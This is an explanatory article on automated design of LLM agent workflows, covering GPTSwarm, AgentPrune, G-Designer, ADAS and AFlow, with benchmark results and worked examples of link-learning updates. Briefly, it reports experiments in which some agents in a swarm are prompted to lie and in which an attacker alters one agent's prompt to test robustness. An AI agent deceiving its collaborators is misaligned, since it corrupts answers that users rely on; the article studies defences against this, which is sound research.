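# Automated design of LLM agent workflows and routing among prompts, roles and base models

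## What is an agent workflow, and which parts of it can be designed automatically?

An agent workflow combines several calls to a large language model (LLM), often with other steps such as running code or searching documents, to answer a query. Engineers built the first workflows by hand. They wrote a prompt for each call, picked the model to run it, and decided which outputs to pass to it. Newer methods make some of these choices automatically. They test candidate workflows on problems with known answers and keep the ones that score well, or they train a small model to pick a suitable workflow for each query.

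### A query answered by one call and by several

A short programming problem can show the parts of an agent workflow. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) includes a task, written to test language models, that asks for a function that takes a non-empty list of whole numbers and returns the sum of the odd elements in even positions. In one of the task's examples, the function should return 12 for the list 5, 8, 7, 1, because Python counts positions from zero, which puts the odd numbers 5 and 7 in positions 0 and 2.

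The simplest system sends this text to a model once and accepts the function it returns. A function that counts positions from one would return 1 for the example list, and a single call has no step to catch the mistake. Codex, the model Chen and colleagues tested, passed this task's tests with probability 0.17 per attempt. Current models solve nearly all problems of this kind on the first attempt, but the low figure from 2021 makes the arithmetic of a workflow easy to follow.

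A small workflow adds a test step and a repair step. One call writes a draft, and an ordinary program runs it on the example lists. If the draft fails, another call corrects it using the task, the failed draft and the error message. *AFlow* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) presents a slightly larger workflow of this type, which its search method found for short Python tasks. Three calls write one draft each, a fourth picks the best draft, a test step runs it, and further calls repair it if it fails. Counting the repair rounds inside the test step, a query uses between four and eight model calls instead of one.

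The order of the steps affects the result. Suppose each draft is right with probability 0.17, independently of the others. Running all three drafts on the tests would find a correct one in 1 − 0.83³, or 43%, of cases, provided the tests expose every wrong draft. The workflow that Zhang and colleagues show picks a draft before testing, so the right draft has to be chosen from its text alone.

The base model is the LLM that a call goes to, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. The prompt is the instructions that accompany the query, and the role is the job that the prompt assigns, which in this example is programmer or reviser. An agent is a base model with a particular prompt, role and set of tools, so two agents can share one base model and differ only in their instructions. *OOPMAS* (2026), a paper on building workflows query by query, adds to this definition a state, which holds the agent's conversation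 history and intermediate results. *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (Feng, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent more narrowly, as a model that runs in a loop with tools and memory and adapts its actions to feedback. Most of the agents in a workflow do less than this.

The structure of a workflow is the set of calls it contains, the order in which they run, and the outputs that each one reads. Researchers write it either as a graph, with calls as nodes and the flow of information as links, or as a program. A program can express a condition such as "if the tests fail, call the reviser" in one line, but a simple graph has no natural way to express it. Zhang and colleagues chose code for AFlow for this reason, while the earlier method GPTSwarm works on graphs. A run may not use every call in the structure. For example, it skips the reviser if the first draft passes its tests.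 The survey *From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs* (Yue, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes the reusable template from the graph that one run uses.

An operator is a ready-made group of calls that a search can insert as a unit. AFlow starts with seven operators, including Ensemble, which picks one of several answers, and Test, which runs code and has the model rewrite it if it fails.

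### Patterns that people designed by hand

Researchers had found several useful arrangements before anyone automated the search. These now serve as building blocks and as the baselines that an automatically designed workflow has to beat.

Chain of thought changes only the prompt. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) gave the model a few worked examples with intermediate steps, and the model then wrote out its own steps before answering. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced self-consistency, which runs the same model several times on a question and keeps the most common answer. Self-refinement, from *Self-Refine* (2023), uses one model with three prompts to write an answer, criticise it and improve it. The model repeats the last two steps until it meets a stopping condition.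 In debate, from *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023), several agents answer separately, then read one another's answers and revise their own over several rounds. A vote usually settles the final answer.

The patterns differ in how much they help. Zhang and colleagues tested them with GPT-4o-mini on six benchmarks. A single call averaged 72.8, chain of thought 74.7, a form of debate 75.1, and self-consistency with five answers 76.0. Self-refinement averaged 70.7, lower than the single call, which suggests that having a model criticize its own answer can make the answer worse when there is no outside test to check it against.

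Debate is also hard to evaluate because it includes a vote, which may account for much of its benefit. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, separated the two by having five agents vote without discussion. With the small model Llama 3.1 8B, a single agent averaged 62% over seven benchmarks, the best form of debate 70% and the vote alone 72%. With Qwen2.5 7B, the vote also beat debate, 77% to 74%, but the two are level if one set of arithmetic problems is excluded. With both models, discussion added little beyond the vote. *Voting or Consensus?* (2025) found that accuracy fell as the number of debate rounds rose. An elaborate workflow that includes a vote therefore needs to be compared with the vote alone.

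Even voting helps less as base models improve. Loo (2025), in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, used a model to pick the most consistent of several answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 98% with one answer to 99.6% with fifteen, but this used about fifteen times as many tokens (the word fragments by which providers bill). On a question-answering benchmark with 250 questions, a smaller Gemini model gained 0.4 percentage points from twenty answers, equivalent to one question.

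### What a method can choose

An automatic method can choose a workflow's prompts, roles, structure and base models, but most methods choose only some of these and leave the rest to the engineer. *Multi-agent Architecture Search via Agentic Supernet* (Zhang, Niu and colleagues, 2025), which introduced MaAS, sorts earlier work by the part it automates. DSPy and EvoPrompt improve prompts, GPTSwarm adjusts the links between agents, and AutoAgents generates agent profiles. AFlow searches over prompts and structure together, but it fixes the base model, its randomness setting and the output format to keep the search manageable.

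Automating the choice of base model came late. Yue, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observed in *MasRouter* that existing multi-agent systems often rely on one base model, even though a larger model does not always beat a smaller one. Their method picks a structure, a set of roles, and each agent's base model from lists that people write beforehand.

These choices interact. A new link changes what information an agent receives, and therefore what its prompt has to do. Yue and colleagues warn in their survey that good prompts can make a poor structure look competitive while raising its cost. A higher final score does not by itself show which part of the workflow caused the improvement.

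Methods also differ in whether they design one workflow for a whole task or one for each query. *Do We Always Need Query-Level Workflows?* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) defines both approaches. Task-level design searches for the one workflow W with the highest average score on a set of sample queries, then uses W for every later query of the same kind. Query-level design learns a generator, a function that takes a query q and returns a workflow W(q) for that query alone. Training adjusts the generator to maximize the average score of the workflows it returns.

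In the programming example, task-level design would send every problem through the same three drafts and test step. Query-level design could answer an easy problem with one call and save the larger team for a hard one. Zhang and colleagues make this case for MaAS, arguing that advanced algebra may justify many calls but elementary arithmetic does not. However, producing a workflow for every query also takes effort, and Wang and colleagues argue that this effort brings little benefit for many simple or similar queries.

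The boundary between task-level and query-level design is less firm than the definitions suggest. A condition written in advance, whether by an engineer or by automated search, still counts as task-level design, even if it sends different queries down different paths. An example is "revise if the test fails". MaAS learns one probability distribution over workflows from a whole benchmark, then samples a workflow for each query. It therefore has features of both levels, and *RobustFlow* (2025) lists it as task-level while *FlowBank* (2026) lists it as query-level. FlowBank's own method also falls between the levels because it prepares a small collection of workflows in advance and selects one for each query.

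### The objective and the size of the search

A search needs a measure of what counts as better. In the survey by Yue and colleagues the general objective is, in simplified notation:

maximise E[ R − λC ]

R is the score of one run, for example 1 if the code passes its tests and 0 if it fails. C is the cost of the run in tokens, money or time. The weight λ (lambda) sets how much score the designer will give up to save one unit of cost. E is the average over queries, over the workflows the method may pick for a query, and over the randomness in the models' outputs.

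An invented example shows what λ does. Suppose workflow A scores 0.90 at one cent per query, and workflow B scores 0.94 at five cents. B gains 0.04 for four extra cents, or 0.01 for each extra cent. The objective therefore favours B if λ is below 0.01 and A if λ is above 0.01, so the choice between them depends on how much money it is worth spending to avoid a mistake.

MaAS and MasRouter both optimise this formula. AFlow's stated objective includes only the score, which is equivalent to setting λ to zero, and Zhang and colleagues measure cost afterwards. Apart from a cap on complexity in the search prompt, little in the method favours four calls over eight.

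A method has to run a workflow to measure R, because R cannot be computed from the workflow's description. It also cannot improve the workflow the way engineers train a neural network, by computing how a small change in each number would alter the result. Prompts are text, and many model calls go through a provider's interface that returns only an answer.

There are too many possible workflows to test them all. If a workflow has d possible links, each either present or absent, there are 2^d structures. Five agents in a fixed order, each able to read the output of any earlier one, have 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 possible links and so 1,024 structures. Ten agents have 45 possible links and about 35 trillion structures. If each of the five agents can also use any of five base models and any of five candidate prompts, there are 1,024 × 5⁵ × 5⁵, or ten billion, workflows. Each would have to be run on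 a whole set of sample queries. AFlow tries 20 candidates in a search. The methods therefore differ mainly in how they choose which few candidates to test.

### How researchers score the results

Researchers split a benchmark's problems into a validation set for choosing among workflows and a test set for reporting the result. They use separate problems because the workflow that scores best out of many has usually had some luck on the validation set, so its score there tends to be too high. Zhang and colleagues put a fifth of the problems in the validation set and the rest in the test set. HumanEval, the benchmark that contains the programming example, has 164 problems, so about 33 are used for validation and 131 for testing. Solving one more test problem raises the reported score by 0.76 percentage points.

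The measure depends on the type of answer. For code it is usually pass@1, the share of problems that a system solves with one submitted program. Chen and colleagues defined the general form, pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k programs passes all the tests. At a success rate of 0.17 per attempt, pass@10 would be about 84%, so k must be reported with the score. A workflow that writes three drafts internally and submits one is still scored by pass@1. For mathematics the solve rate is the share of problems with a correct final answer. For questions with short written answers, F1 gives partial credit for shared words. It combines the share of words in the system's answer that are correct with the share of expected words that the answer includes. If the expected answer is "Marie Curie", the answer "Madame Marie Curie" earns 0.8.

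Seven benchmarks recur in this literature. The scores below are for one plain call to GPT-4o-mini, the model used in many of the experiments. The MMLU score comes from Yue and colleagues, and the others come from Zhang and colleagues.

| Benchmark | Contents | Measure | Plain call (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 164 hand-written Python problems with 7.7 tests each on average | pass@1 | 87.0 |
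| MBPP | 974 short Python tasks for entry-level programmers, with three tests each | pass@1 | 71.8 |
| GSM8K | about 8,500 school mathematics problems in words | solve rate | 92.7 |
| MATH | harder mathematics problems, here only the top difficulty level in four topics | solve rate | 48.6 |
| HotpotQA | questions that require evidence from several documents | F1 | 68.1 |
| DROP | questions about a passage that require steps such as counting or adding | F1 | 68.3 |
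| MMLU | multiple-choice questions in many subjects, from medicine to formal logic | accuracy | 77.8 |

Papers that report results on the same benchmark may use different problems from it. In the MasRouter experiments, the same GPT-4o-mini scored 66.1% on MATH with a plain call, more than 17 points above the figure in the table. The most likely reason is that Zhang and colleagues kept only 617 problems of the highest difficulty.

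Several of these benchmarks also leave little room for improvement. In 2021, Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval problems on the first attempt. The best workflow that Wang and colleagues found when they ran AFlow's search scored 99.2% on HumanEval and 96.6% on GSM8K. Much of the published evidence for automatic design comes from older and weaker base models, which made frequent errors for a workflow to correct.

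### From hand-written pipelines to automatic search

In the first multi-agent systems, such as CAMEL, AutoGen and MetaGPT in 2023, engineers wrote the prompts, defined the agents' profiles and set how messages passed between them by hand. Automation began with single parts, mainly the prompts and the links between agents. In 2024, ADAS, AgentSquare and AFlow searched over many parts of a system at once.

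Automated workflow design took most of its techniques from neural architecture search, a branch of machine learning that automates the layout of neural networks. Zhang and colleagues trace each borrowing. GPTSwarm uses reinforcement learning, which makes choices more likely after they lead to good scores. EvoAgent uses evolutionary search, which varies and selects among a population of candidates. AFlow uses Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of candidates and returns more often to the promising branches. Neural architecture search later replaced these techniques with one that needs less computation, which is to train a single large network, a supernet, that contains all the candidates as parts. MaAS applies the supernet to workflows.

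Three surveys from 2026 organise the field in different ways. *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (2026), which shares its name with the ADAS method, classifies 33 methods by what they optimise, how they search, how they represent a design and what feedback they use. Yue and colleagues cover 77 works, 39 of which optimise workflows directly, and sort the methods by whether the structure is fixed before deployment, just before a query runs, or during the run. Feng and colleagues take the broadest view, treating workflow optimisation as one part of organising a task, alongside coordinating agents and tracking a system's state while it runs.

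The choice of representation matters in all of these maps because a representation that can express more workflows is harder to search. Code can describe any workflow, including many that crash or make no sense, and every failed candidate uses up part of the search budget. Yue and colleagues conclude that the representation and the quality of the scoring often limit a search more than the search algorithm does.

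## How does GPTSwarm learn which agents should be connected?

*GPTSwarm* (Zhuge, Wang and colleagues, 2024) starts with agents that people have already written and learns which of them should read one another's outputs. It gives every possible link between agents a probability, then raises or lowers that probability according to how well the system scores with and without the link. Most later methods for learning links keep this scheme and change one part of it.

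### A swarm as a graph of graphs

Each node in GPTSwarm is one operation, such as a model call, a web search or a program run. A link passes one node's output to another node, which also receives the original query. An agent is a small graph of these nodes, one of which returns the agent's answer. The graph must be a directed acyclic graph (DAG), which means that following the links never leads back to an earlier node. Each node can therefore run once, after all the nodes whose output it reads.

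A swarm joins several agents into one larger graph. The links inside each agent stay as designed, and the search changes only the links between nodes of different agents. One extra node collects the agents' answers and returns a final one, for example by majority vote.

In one experiment, a swarm of six single-node agents had 36 possible links, which is consistent with 30 between agents, counting both directions, plus six to the final vote. These links can be combined in about 69 billion ways, although many combinations contain cycles and so do not qualify. An agent with no remaining path to the final node drops out of the swarm.

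### From choosing links to adjusting probabilities

A link is either present or absent, so there is no small change to make to it and no slope to follow. Zhuge and colleagues therefore search for good probabilities instead of a good graph. Each possible link i has a probability θᵢ (theta). To draw a graph, the program goes through the links in turn, skips any that would close a cycle, and includes each of the others with its probability. The objective is the average score of the graphs drawn this way:

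maximise E[ u(G) ] over θ, with G drawn using θ

Here u(G) is the score of graph G on the task. Probabilities can change by small amounts, and REINFORCE, an algorithm that Ronald Williams published in 1992, estimates which changes would raise the average. It draws M graphs, runs them, and computes

gradient ≈ (1/M) Σ u(Gₖ) ∇ log p(Gₖ)

where p(G) is the probability of drawing graph G. Leaving cycles aside, p(G) is the product of θᵢ for every link that is present and 1 − θᵢ for every link that is absent. The term for link i is therefore 1/θᵢ if the graph contains the link and −1/(1 − θᵢ) if it does not. High scores with the link push its probability up, and high scores without it push the probability down.

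In an invented example, a checking agent can read from a solver (link A) and from an agent with a misleading prompt (link B). Both links start with a probability of 0.5, so each one's contribution to the update is the graph's score multiplied by +2 if the link is present or −2 if it is absent.

| Sampled graph | Score | Term for link A | Term for link B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 1 | +2 | −2 |
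| A and B | 1 | +2 | +2 |
| B only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| neither | 1 | −2 | −2 |
| Average | | +0.5 | −0.5 |

With a learning rate of 0.1, the probability of link A rises from 0.5 to 0.55 and that of link B falls from 0.5 to 0.45. The next four graphs are therefore slightly more likely to contain A and slightly less likely to contain B.

The estimate is noisy. Suppose all four graphs score 1 on an easy question, and A happens to appear in three of them. A's gradient is then (2 + 2 + 2 − 2)/4 = +1, and its probability rises to 0.6 even though the scores contain no information about A. Such changes cancel out over many samples, but each sample requires a full run of the swarm. Subtracting a constant from every score can reduce the noise without changing the average update. Here, subtracting 1 makes the update zero. Zhuge and colleagues subtracted 0.4 in their crossword experiment, so an empty grid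 counted as −0.4 and a perfect one as 0.6.

REINFORCE also gives every link in a graph the same credit, and only comparison with other graphs corrects the mistakes this causes. In the second row of the table, link B gains as much as link A, even if the checker answered correctly in spite of B.

### Improving each prompt from its own history

GPTSwarm improves prompts through a separate procedure called node optimisation. Each node keeps a history of its inputs and outputs. After a run, an improver takes this history, the node's current prompt and a short description of its job, and writes a new prompt. In Zhuge and colleagues' example, a node with the prompt "generate Python code" returns 1.0 when the task requires a whole number, so the improver adds an instruction to pay attention to data types.

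The procedure updates each prompt as if all the others were fixed. This keeps the search small, but it relies on each node having a separate job, because a new prompt in one node changes the inputs of the nodes after it.

In the programming experiment, the improver changed only the worked examples in a node's prompt. After every four new problems, it drew a new set of up to four examples from the node's current ones and from recent successes. It then tried the old and new sets on the node's last ten inputs and kept the one that led to more programs passing the tests printed in the problem.

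### What the 2024 experiments found

The experiment on MMLU tested whether learning could cut harmful agents out of a swarm. Half of the agents answered normally, and the other half were prompted to lie. With three agents of each kind, the swarm recovered to the accuracy of a single truthful agent, about 83% on 153 questions, but did not exceed it. Zhuge and colleagues attribute the lack of further improvement to the truthful agents' identical prompts. A debate among the same six agents scored 57.5%. DyLAN, which rates agents and removes the weakest, scored 83.7%, one more correct answer than GPTSwarm, but its optimisation cost $106 against GPTSwarm's $5.

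Zhuge and colleagues then gave seven agents different roles, such as botanist, pilot and sommelier. After learning, the swarm beat the single agent by 2.1 ± 1.1 percentage points over five training runs, or about three questions. They did not compare the swarm with a plain vote among seven unlinked agents, so the gain may not have come from the links.

The crossword experiment is the main evidence that learned links can improve a system of ordinary agents. It connected three agents, which used chain of thought, Reflexion (which criticises and revises a draft) and tree of thought (which explores several partial solutions). The agents ran on GPT-3.5-Turbo and solved 5 × 5 puzzles. Every link started at a probability of 10%. After ten updates of 20 graphs each, the share of correct words had risen from 0.465 ± 0.051 to 0.575 ± 0.028. Running the three agents separately and taking the best result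 on each puzzle gave 0.320.

More links mean more computation, so Zhuge and colleagues also tested random graphs with the same average number of links, about 33. These scored 0.510 ± 0.055. The gap to the learned graphs is 0.065, with a standard error of √(0.028² + 0.055²), or about 0.062. If the errors are normally distributed, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about three times in ten. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that the choice of links mattered, as opposed to their number.

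The experiment also used the same 20 puzzles for optimisation and evaluation, so some of the improvement may be specific to them. The score counted only the best grid a swarm returned, which favours swarms that return many candidates. One learned set of probabilities did carry over to a stronger model, GPT-4-Turbo, where it scored 0.800 ± 0.062 against 0.668 for tree of thought. That test used the same puzzles and cost $378, nearly six times as much as tree of thought.

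On HumanEval, node optimisation, which changes prompts rather than links, raised accuracy from 76% to 88%, but the evaluation included the problems that supplied the worked examples. GPT-4o-mini later reached a similar score, 87.0%, with a plain call. The result on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web searches and file reading, involved no optimisation. Seven tree-of-thought agents with a final vote scored 30.6% on the easiest level, against 25.7% for one such agent, and took almost six times as long.

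### Pruning links, and drawing a graph for each query

Later researchers first tried to reduce the cost of communication between agents. In *Cut the Crap*, Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2024) connected four GPT-3.5 agents as densely as possible and then deleted links at random. Accuracy on MMLU rose by up to 2.8% when they removed 10% to 30% of the links. Work on MASS, a later method that optimises prompts and structure in turn, likewise found that graph optimisation mainly removes links.

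AgentPrune, the method in *Cut the Crap*, starts from an existing dense graph and learns which links to delete, both within a round of discussion and between rounds. Each link has a weight, which a version of REINFORCE trains on as few as five or ten queries, with a penalty that favours simple patterns of weights. AgentPrune then deletes a fixed share of the links in one step, choosing those with the lowest weights, and uses the pruned graph for the remaining queries.

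AgentPrune's savings are better established than its accuracy gains. With five GPT-4 agents on GSM8K, adding it to GPTSwarm cut the total cost from $235 to $57 and raised accuracy from 89.7% to 90.6%. On MMLU, it halved the cost, but accuracy fell by 0.9 points. Across six benchmarks, a complete graph, in which every pair of agents is linked, averaged 86.6, while a pruned complete graph averaged 89.7. But the pruned version also passed messages between rounds, so pruning may not explain the whole difference.

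In the same experiments, GPTSwarm's learned graph averaged 86.8, only 0.2 points above the complete graph, which required no learning. Zhang and colleagues report two HumanEval scores for GPTSwarm, 84.5 and 88.5, and the published average matches the lower one. With the higher score, the lead would be 0.9 points.

AgentPrune and GPTSwarm both produce one graph for a whole task. *G-Designer* (Zhang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) instead trains a small neural network to produce a graph for each query. A text-embedding model turns the query and every agent's role and tools into lists of numbers. The network combines these, starting from a simple chain of agents, and outputs a probability for every link. A second step removes weak links and keeps the result close to the starting chain. Training still uses REINFORCE, but it now adjusts the network's weights, so what the network learns from one query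 can affect the graph for another. Training used 40 or 80 queries per benchmark.

For a simple function that returns the length of a string, G-Designer kept only two of five agents, an algorithm designer and a programmer. Removing the query from the network's input lowered accuracy from 95.0% to 90.3% on GSM8K and from 84.5% to 81.3% on MMLU, which suggests that the network uses the query. Removing the starting chain lowered accuracy by half a point or less.

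The overall benefit of a separate graph for each query is less clear. G-Designer averaged 89.8 over the six benchmarks, and AgentPrune's fixed graph averaged 89.7 with the same number of GPT-4 agents. The two methods scored identically on two of the benchmarks. The comparison is not exact because the number of discussion rounds differed, but it makes a large gain from per-query design unlikely.

Learned structures did better when an attacker changed one agent's prompt. Some simple structures lost up to 11 points on MMLU, while GPTSwarm and G-Designer each lost 0.3. This agrees with the original MMLU experiment, although Zhang and colleagues attribute GPTSwarm's resistance to its node optimisation rather than its links.

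*DynaSwarm* (Leong and Wu, 2025) builds on GPTSwarm's design but replaces REINFORCE with an actor-critic method, in which a second small network predicts the score to expect from the current probabilities. The update then depends on how far a graph's score is above or below that prediction. The prediction serves the same purpose as the constant 0.4 in the crossword experiment, but it adjusts as learning proceeds. The method also keeps the four best graphs found during training and fine-tunes a language model to pick one of them for each query.

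With Llama 3 8B, DynaSwarm raised the crossword score from GPTSwarm's 0.447 to 0.483. The actor-critic rule without the selector scored 0.459, and REINFORCE with the selector scored 0.462, so each change alone added a little more than one point. On MMLU, the full method gained 1.2 points. With Llama 3 70B, gains ranged from 1.1 to 1.7 points across five benchmarks. These figures are medians of five runs without error bars, and most of the gains are no larger than the uncertainty in the earlier experiments.

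Leong and Wu also reran GPTSwarm against a single tree-of-thought agent, which offers a check on the original crossword claim. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPTSwarm scored 0.684 and tree of thought scored 0.662. With Llama 3 70B, the scores were 0.654 and 0.647, and GPTSwarm took more than twice as long. GPTSwarm's lead was about 0.02 or less, compared with 0.13 in the 2024 test with GPT-4-Turbo, though that test used a different swarm.

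### Credit for single links, and a test on a newer model

*Graph-GRPO* (Cang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct improvement on REINFORCE for links. It keeps G-Designer's type of network but changes how it assigns credit to links. For each query, the method draws and runs 16 graphs, then computes the success rate of the graphs that contain each link. A link's advantage is its success rate minus the average rate over all links, divided by the standard deviation of the rates. Links with a positive advantage become more likely.

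In the example with two links, both graphs that contain A succeed, so A has a rate of 1. One of the two graphs that contain B succeeds, so B has a rate of 0.5. The average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.25, which gives A an advantage of +1 and B −1. If every graph succeeds, as on the easy question, the rates are equal and the advantages are zero.

With GPT-3.5-Turbo, Graph-GRPO averaged 92.5 over the same six benchmarks, against 91.4 for the previous best method, EIB-Learner. Cang and colleagues took the competing scores from the EIB-Learner paper instead of rerunning the methods, so the one-point lead could come from differences in setup. Their ablation, which gave every link in a graph the same credit, is better evidence. It lowered the average on three benchmarks from 92.5 to 90.7, slightly below EIB-Learner's 91.1 on those benchmarks. This suggests that the improvement came from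 crediting links individually and not simply from comparing graphs within a group.

Other recent work tries to reduce the number of graphs a system has to run. *Reward-Guided Autoregressive Graph Generation for Efficient Multi-Agent Communication Topology Design* (2026) trains a model to predict a graph's score and uses the predictions to tune a graph generator. *Dynamic Generation of Multi-LLM Agents Communication Topologies with Graph Diffusion Models* (2025) also trains a model to predict score and cost, and uses it to guide the step-by-step generation of a graph. *Learning Transferable Topology Priors for Multi-Agent LLM Collaboration Across Domains* (2026) learns starting graphs that a search can reuse across subjects.

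The hardest test for these methods is a comparison with self-consistency on a more recent base model. In *Discovering Efficient and Explainable Communication Topologies for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) ran four link-learning methods on Qwen3-8B. Three, including AgentPrune and G-Designer, averaged between 89.4 and 89.6, and the fourth averaged 88.0, compared with 88.8 for self-consistency. The table shows G-Designer's result alongside two earlier comparisons on the same six benchmarks.

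| Base model | Scores reported by | Plain call | Self-consistency | G-Designer | Lead over self-consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Zhang and colleagues | 81.7 | 84.8 | 89.8 | 5.1 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Cang and colleagues | 80.8 | 83.9 | 90.0 | 6.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | Li and colleagues | 85.8 | 88.8 | 89.6 | 0.9 |

The lead fell from five or six points to less than one. Both the base model and the research group changed, so we can't tell from the table whether the lead shrank because a stronger model leaves fewer errors to correct or because the groups ran the methods differently.

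Li and colleagues also found that the learned graphs still contained unnecessary links. Their method, E2-Explainer, removes one link at a time, reruns the system, and measures the change in the score and in how much the final answers vary. It ranks the links by these effects and trains a small network to predict which ones to keep in a new graph. This cut token use by 20% to 26% and raised average accuracy by 0.4 to 1.1 points, though accuracy fell in seven of the 24 combinations of method and benchmark. Randomly deleting links from G-Designer's graphs usually hurt performance, so many of the links were useful, but REINFORCE had left some unnecessary ones in place.

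### Loops and conditions

A fixed acyclic graph cannot express "revise the program until it passes its tests", because that requires a cycle from the reviser back to the test and a condition that stops the loop. A designer can approximate the loop by placing several copies of the test and the reviser in a row, but this fixes the number of rounds in advance. Every copy also runs even if the first draft passes, unless code inside the nodes prevents it.

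GPTSwarm's programming agent rewrites a program after a failed test, but that condition is written by hand into the agent's procedure, and the search over links cannot change it. Zhuge and colleagues list the fixed structure inside each agent as a limitation. AgentPrune's links between rounds let a later draft use earlier criticism without creating a cycle within a round. An engineer still has to set the number of rounds or write a stopping rule.

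Drawing a new graph for each query does not solve the problem either, because the links are chosen before any agent has produced an output. The survey *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (2026) lists G-Designer, EIB-Learner and several other methods that work this way. Cang and colleagues acknowledge that Graph-GRPO's single graph per query may suit long conversations poorly, since the best links could change from turn to turn. In *Agent Q-Mix* (2026), agents decide during the run. Each agent chooses an action every round, such as broadcasting its answer, asking another agent, checking with a tool or working alone, and reinforcement learning trains these choices. Another solution is to write the workflow as code, as AFlow does.

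## How does AFlow search for a whole workflow written as code?

AFlow searches for a workflow by having an LLM edit a Python program. It runs each edited program on problems with known answers, records whether the score rose or fell, and gives the LLM this record before it edits the same program again. AFlow's design is largely a response to the weaknesses of ADAS, an earlier method that also searched over code.

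### ADAS and its archive of agents

Hu, Lu and Clune introduced ADAS in the 2024 paper *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*. They chose code partly because it can express a wide range of designs, and partly because LLMs are already good at writing it and so should be better at editing a program than a purpose-built graph format.

Meta Agent Search starts with an archive of hand-designed agents such as chain of thought and self-refinement. A framework of under 100 lines supplies basic functions for calling a model and formatting prompts, so the optimiser model only has to write one function that takes a task and returns an answer. In each round, the optimiser model reads the archive, describes a new idea in words, implements it in code, and checks the design twice for novelty. The new agent then runs on the validation set. If it crashes, the optimiser model gets up to five attempts to repair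 it. The agent and its score go into the archive before the next round.

The optimiser model is prompted to write agents that are interesting and new as well as high-scoring. The search on ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few example grids, shows why asking for novelty can help. In round 3 the model wrote an agent that drafts several answers, refines them and combines the best. In rounds 5, 11 and 12 it added different kinds of feedback on the drafts. None of these raised the score much at first, but the best agent combined all three. It solved 13.7% of 60 held-out puzzles, compared with 8.0% for the best hand-designed agent, though the 95% intervals (±3.9 and ±3.2) overlap.

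The gains were larger on DROP and MGSM, a multilingual set of school mathematics problems. With GPT-4 as the optimiser model and GPT-3.5 as the executor, the discovered agent scored 79.4 on DROP, against 65.8 for the best hand-designed agent, and 53.4% on MGSM, against 39.0%. It led by 3.7 points on MMLU and 3.0 on a set of graduate-level science questions, where each score had an uncertainty of more than three points. Hu, Lu and Clune suggest that a workflow can fix mistakes in reading and calculation but can't supply knowledge that the base model lacks.

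The agents found on MGSM also worked on other benchmarks. The best of them scored 69.5% on GSM8K, compared with 43.6% for the strongest hand-designed agent. But the baselines look weak. Chain of thought scored only 34.9% on GSM8K, while Cang and colleagues reported an average of 80.8 for a plain call to GPT-3.5-Turbo over six benchmarks that included GSM8K. Some of the improvement may therefore come from fixing problems that a better baseline prompt would have avoided.

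### One round of AFlow

Zhang and colleagues traced ADAS's main weakness to its archive. ADAS gives its optimiser model every earlier workflow as a complete program, with only its score and its place in the sequence. After 20 or 30 rounds, the prompt is long and most of it has little to do with the next edit. AFlow instead gives the optimiser model one workflow to edit and that workflow's edit history.

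AFlow stores its workflows in a tree. Each node is a workflow that can answer a query from start to finish, unlike a node in GPTSwarm, which is a single operation. Each link represents one edit. For example, if the search creates workflow 7 by adding a test step to workflow 3, workflow 7 becomes a child of workflow 3.

The root of the tree is a blank template, a program with a single model call and no prompt beyond the question. The optimiser model can change the program's code and prompts and insert operators, but the base model, its temperature (the setting that controls randomness) and the output format stay fixed. Besides Ensemble and Test, the operators include ones for generating an answer, formatting it, and reviewing and revising it. The Programmer operator writes a Python program to solve the problem and runs it, with up to three attempts if the program fails. Custom is an ordinary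 model call with a prompt that the optimiser model writes. The other operators have built-in prompts that the search can't change.

Before the first round, AFlow runs the blank template five times on the validation problems and keeps the problems whose scores vary most. A problem that every workflow solves, or that none does, can't help to separate good workflows from bad ones. Each round then has four steps:

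1. **Selection.** AFlow draws a workflow to edit from the three best so far and the blank template.
2. **Expansion.** The optimiser model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the original experiments, receives the workflow's code and prompts, the earlier edits to it with their results, and examples of wrong answers beside the expected ones. It returns a new version with one modification.
3. **Evaluation.** AFlow runs the new workflow five times on the validation set and takes the average score.
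4. **Recording.** AFlow stores the new score and adds the edit to the parent workflow's history as a success or a failure.

The search stops after 20 rounds, or earlier if the three best workflows have not improved for five rounds. A full search makes 100 passes over the validation set, so evaluation takes many more model calls than editing.

Zhang and colleagues call this a variant of Monte Carlo tree search, but it leaves out much of the usual method. Programs that play board games with tree search walk down from the root at every step, favour branches they have rarely visited, and pass each result up to all the earlier positions. AFlow uses its tree mainly to store the history of edits. It picks from a short list of high-scoring workflows anywhere in the tree, doesn't count visits, and passes the result of an edit only to the parent.

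Zhang and colleagues also argue that AFlow will eventually find the best workflow if every useful edit has some chance of appearing, but little follows from this about what a search of 20 rounds will find.

### How the selection formula works

The chance of selecting workflow i is

P(i) = λ/n + (1 − λ) · exp(α(sᵢ − s_max)) / Σⱼ exp(α(sⱼ − s_max))

Here n is the number of candidates, sᵢ is the score of workflow i, and s_max is the best score among them. The first part divides a share λ of the probability equally, so every candidate has some chance of being chosen. The second divides the rest according to score, and α sets how strongly a higher score counts. Zhang and colleagues give λ = 0.2 and α = 0.4.

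Suppose the four candidates score 60, 58, 55 and 50. Each receives 0.2/4 = 0.05 from the first part. For the workflow that scores 58, the exponential is exp(0.4 × (58 − 60)) = 0.449. The four exponentials add up to 1.603, so its share of the second part is 0.449/1.603 = 0.280. Its total chance of being selected is 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.280 = 0.274.

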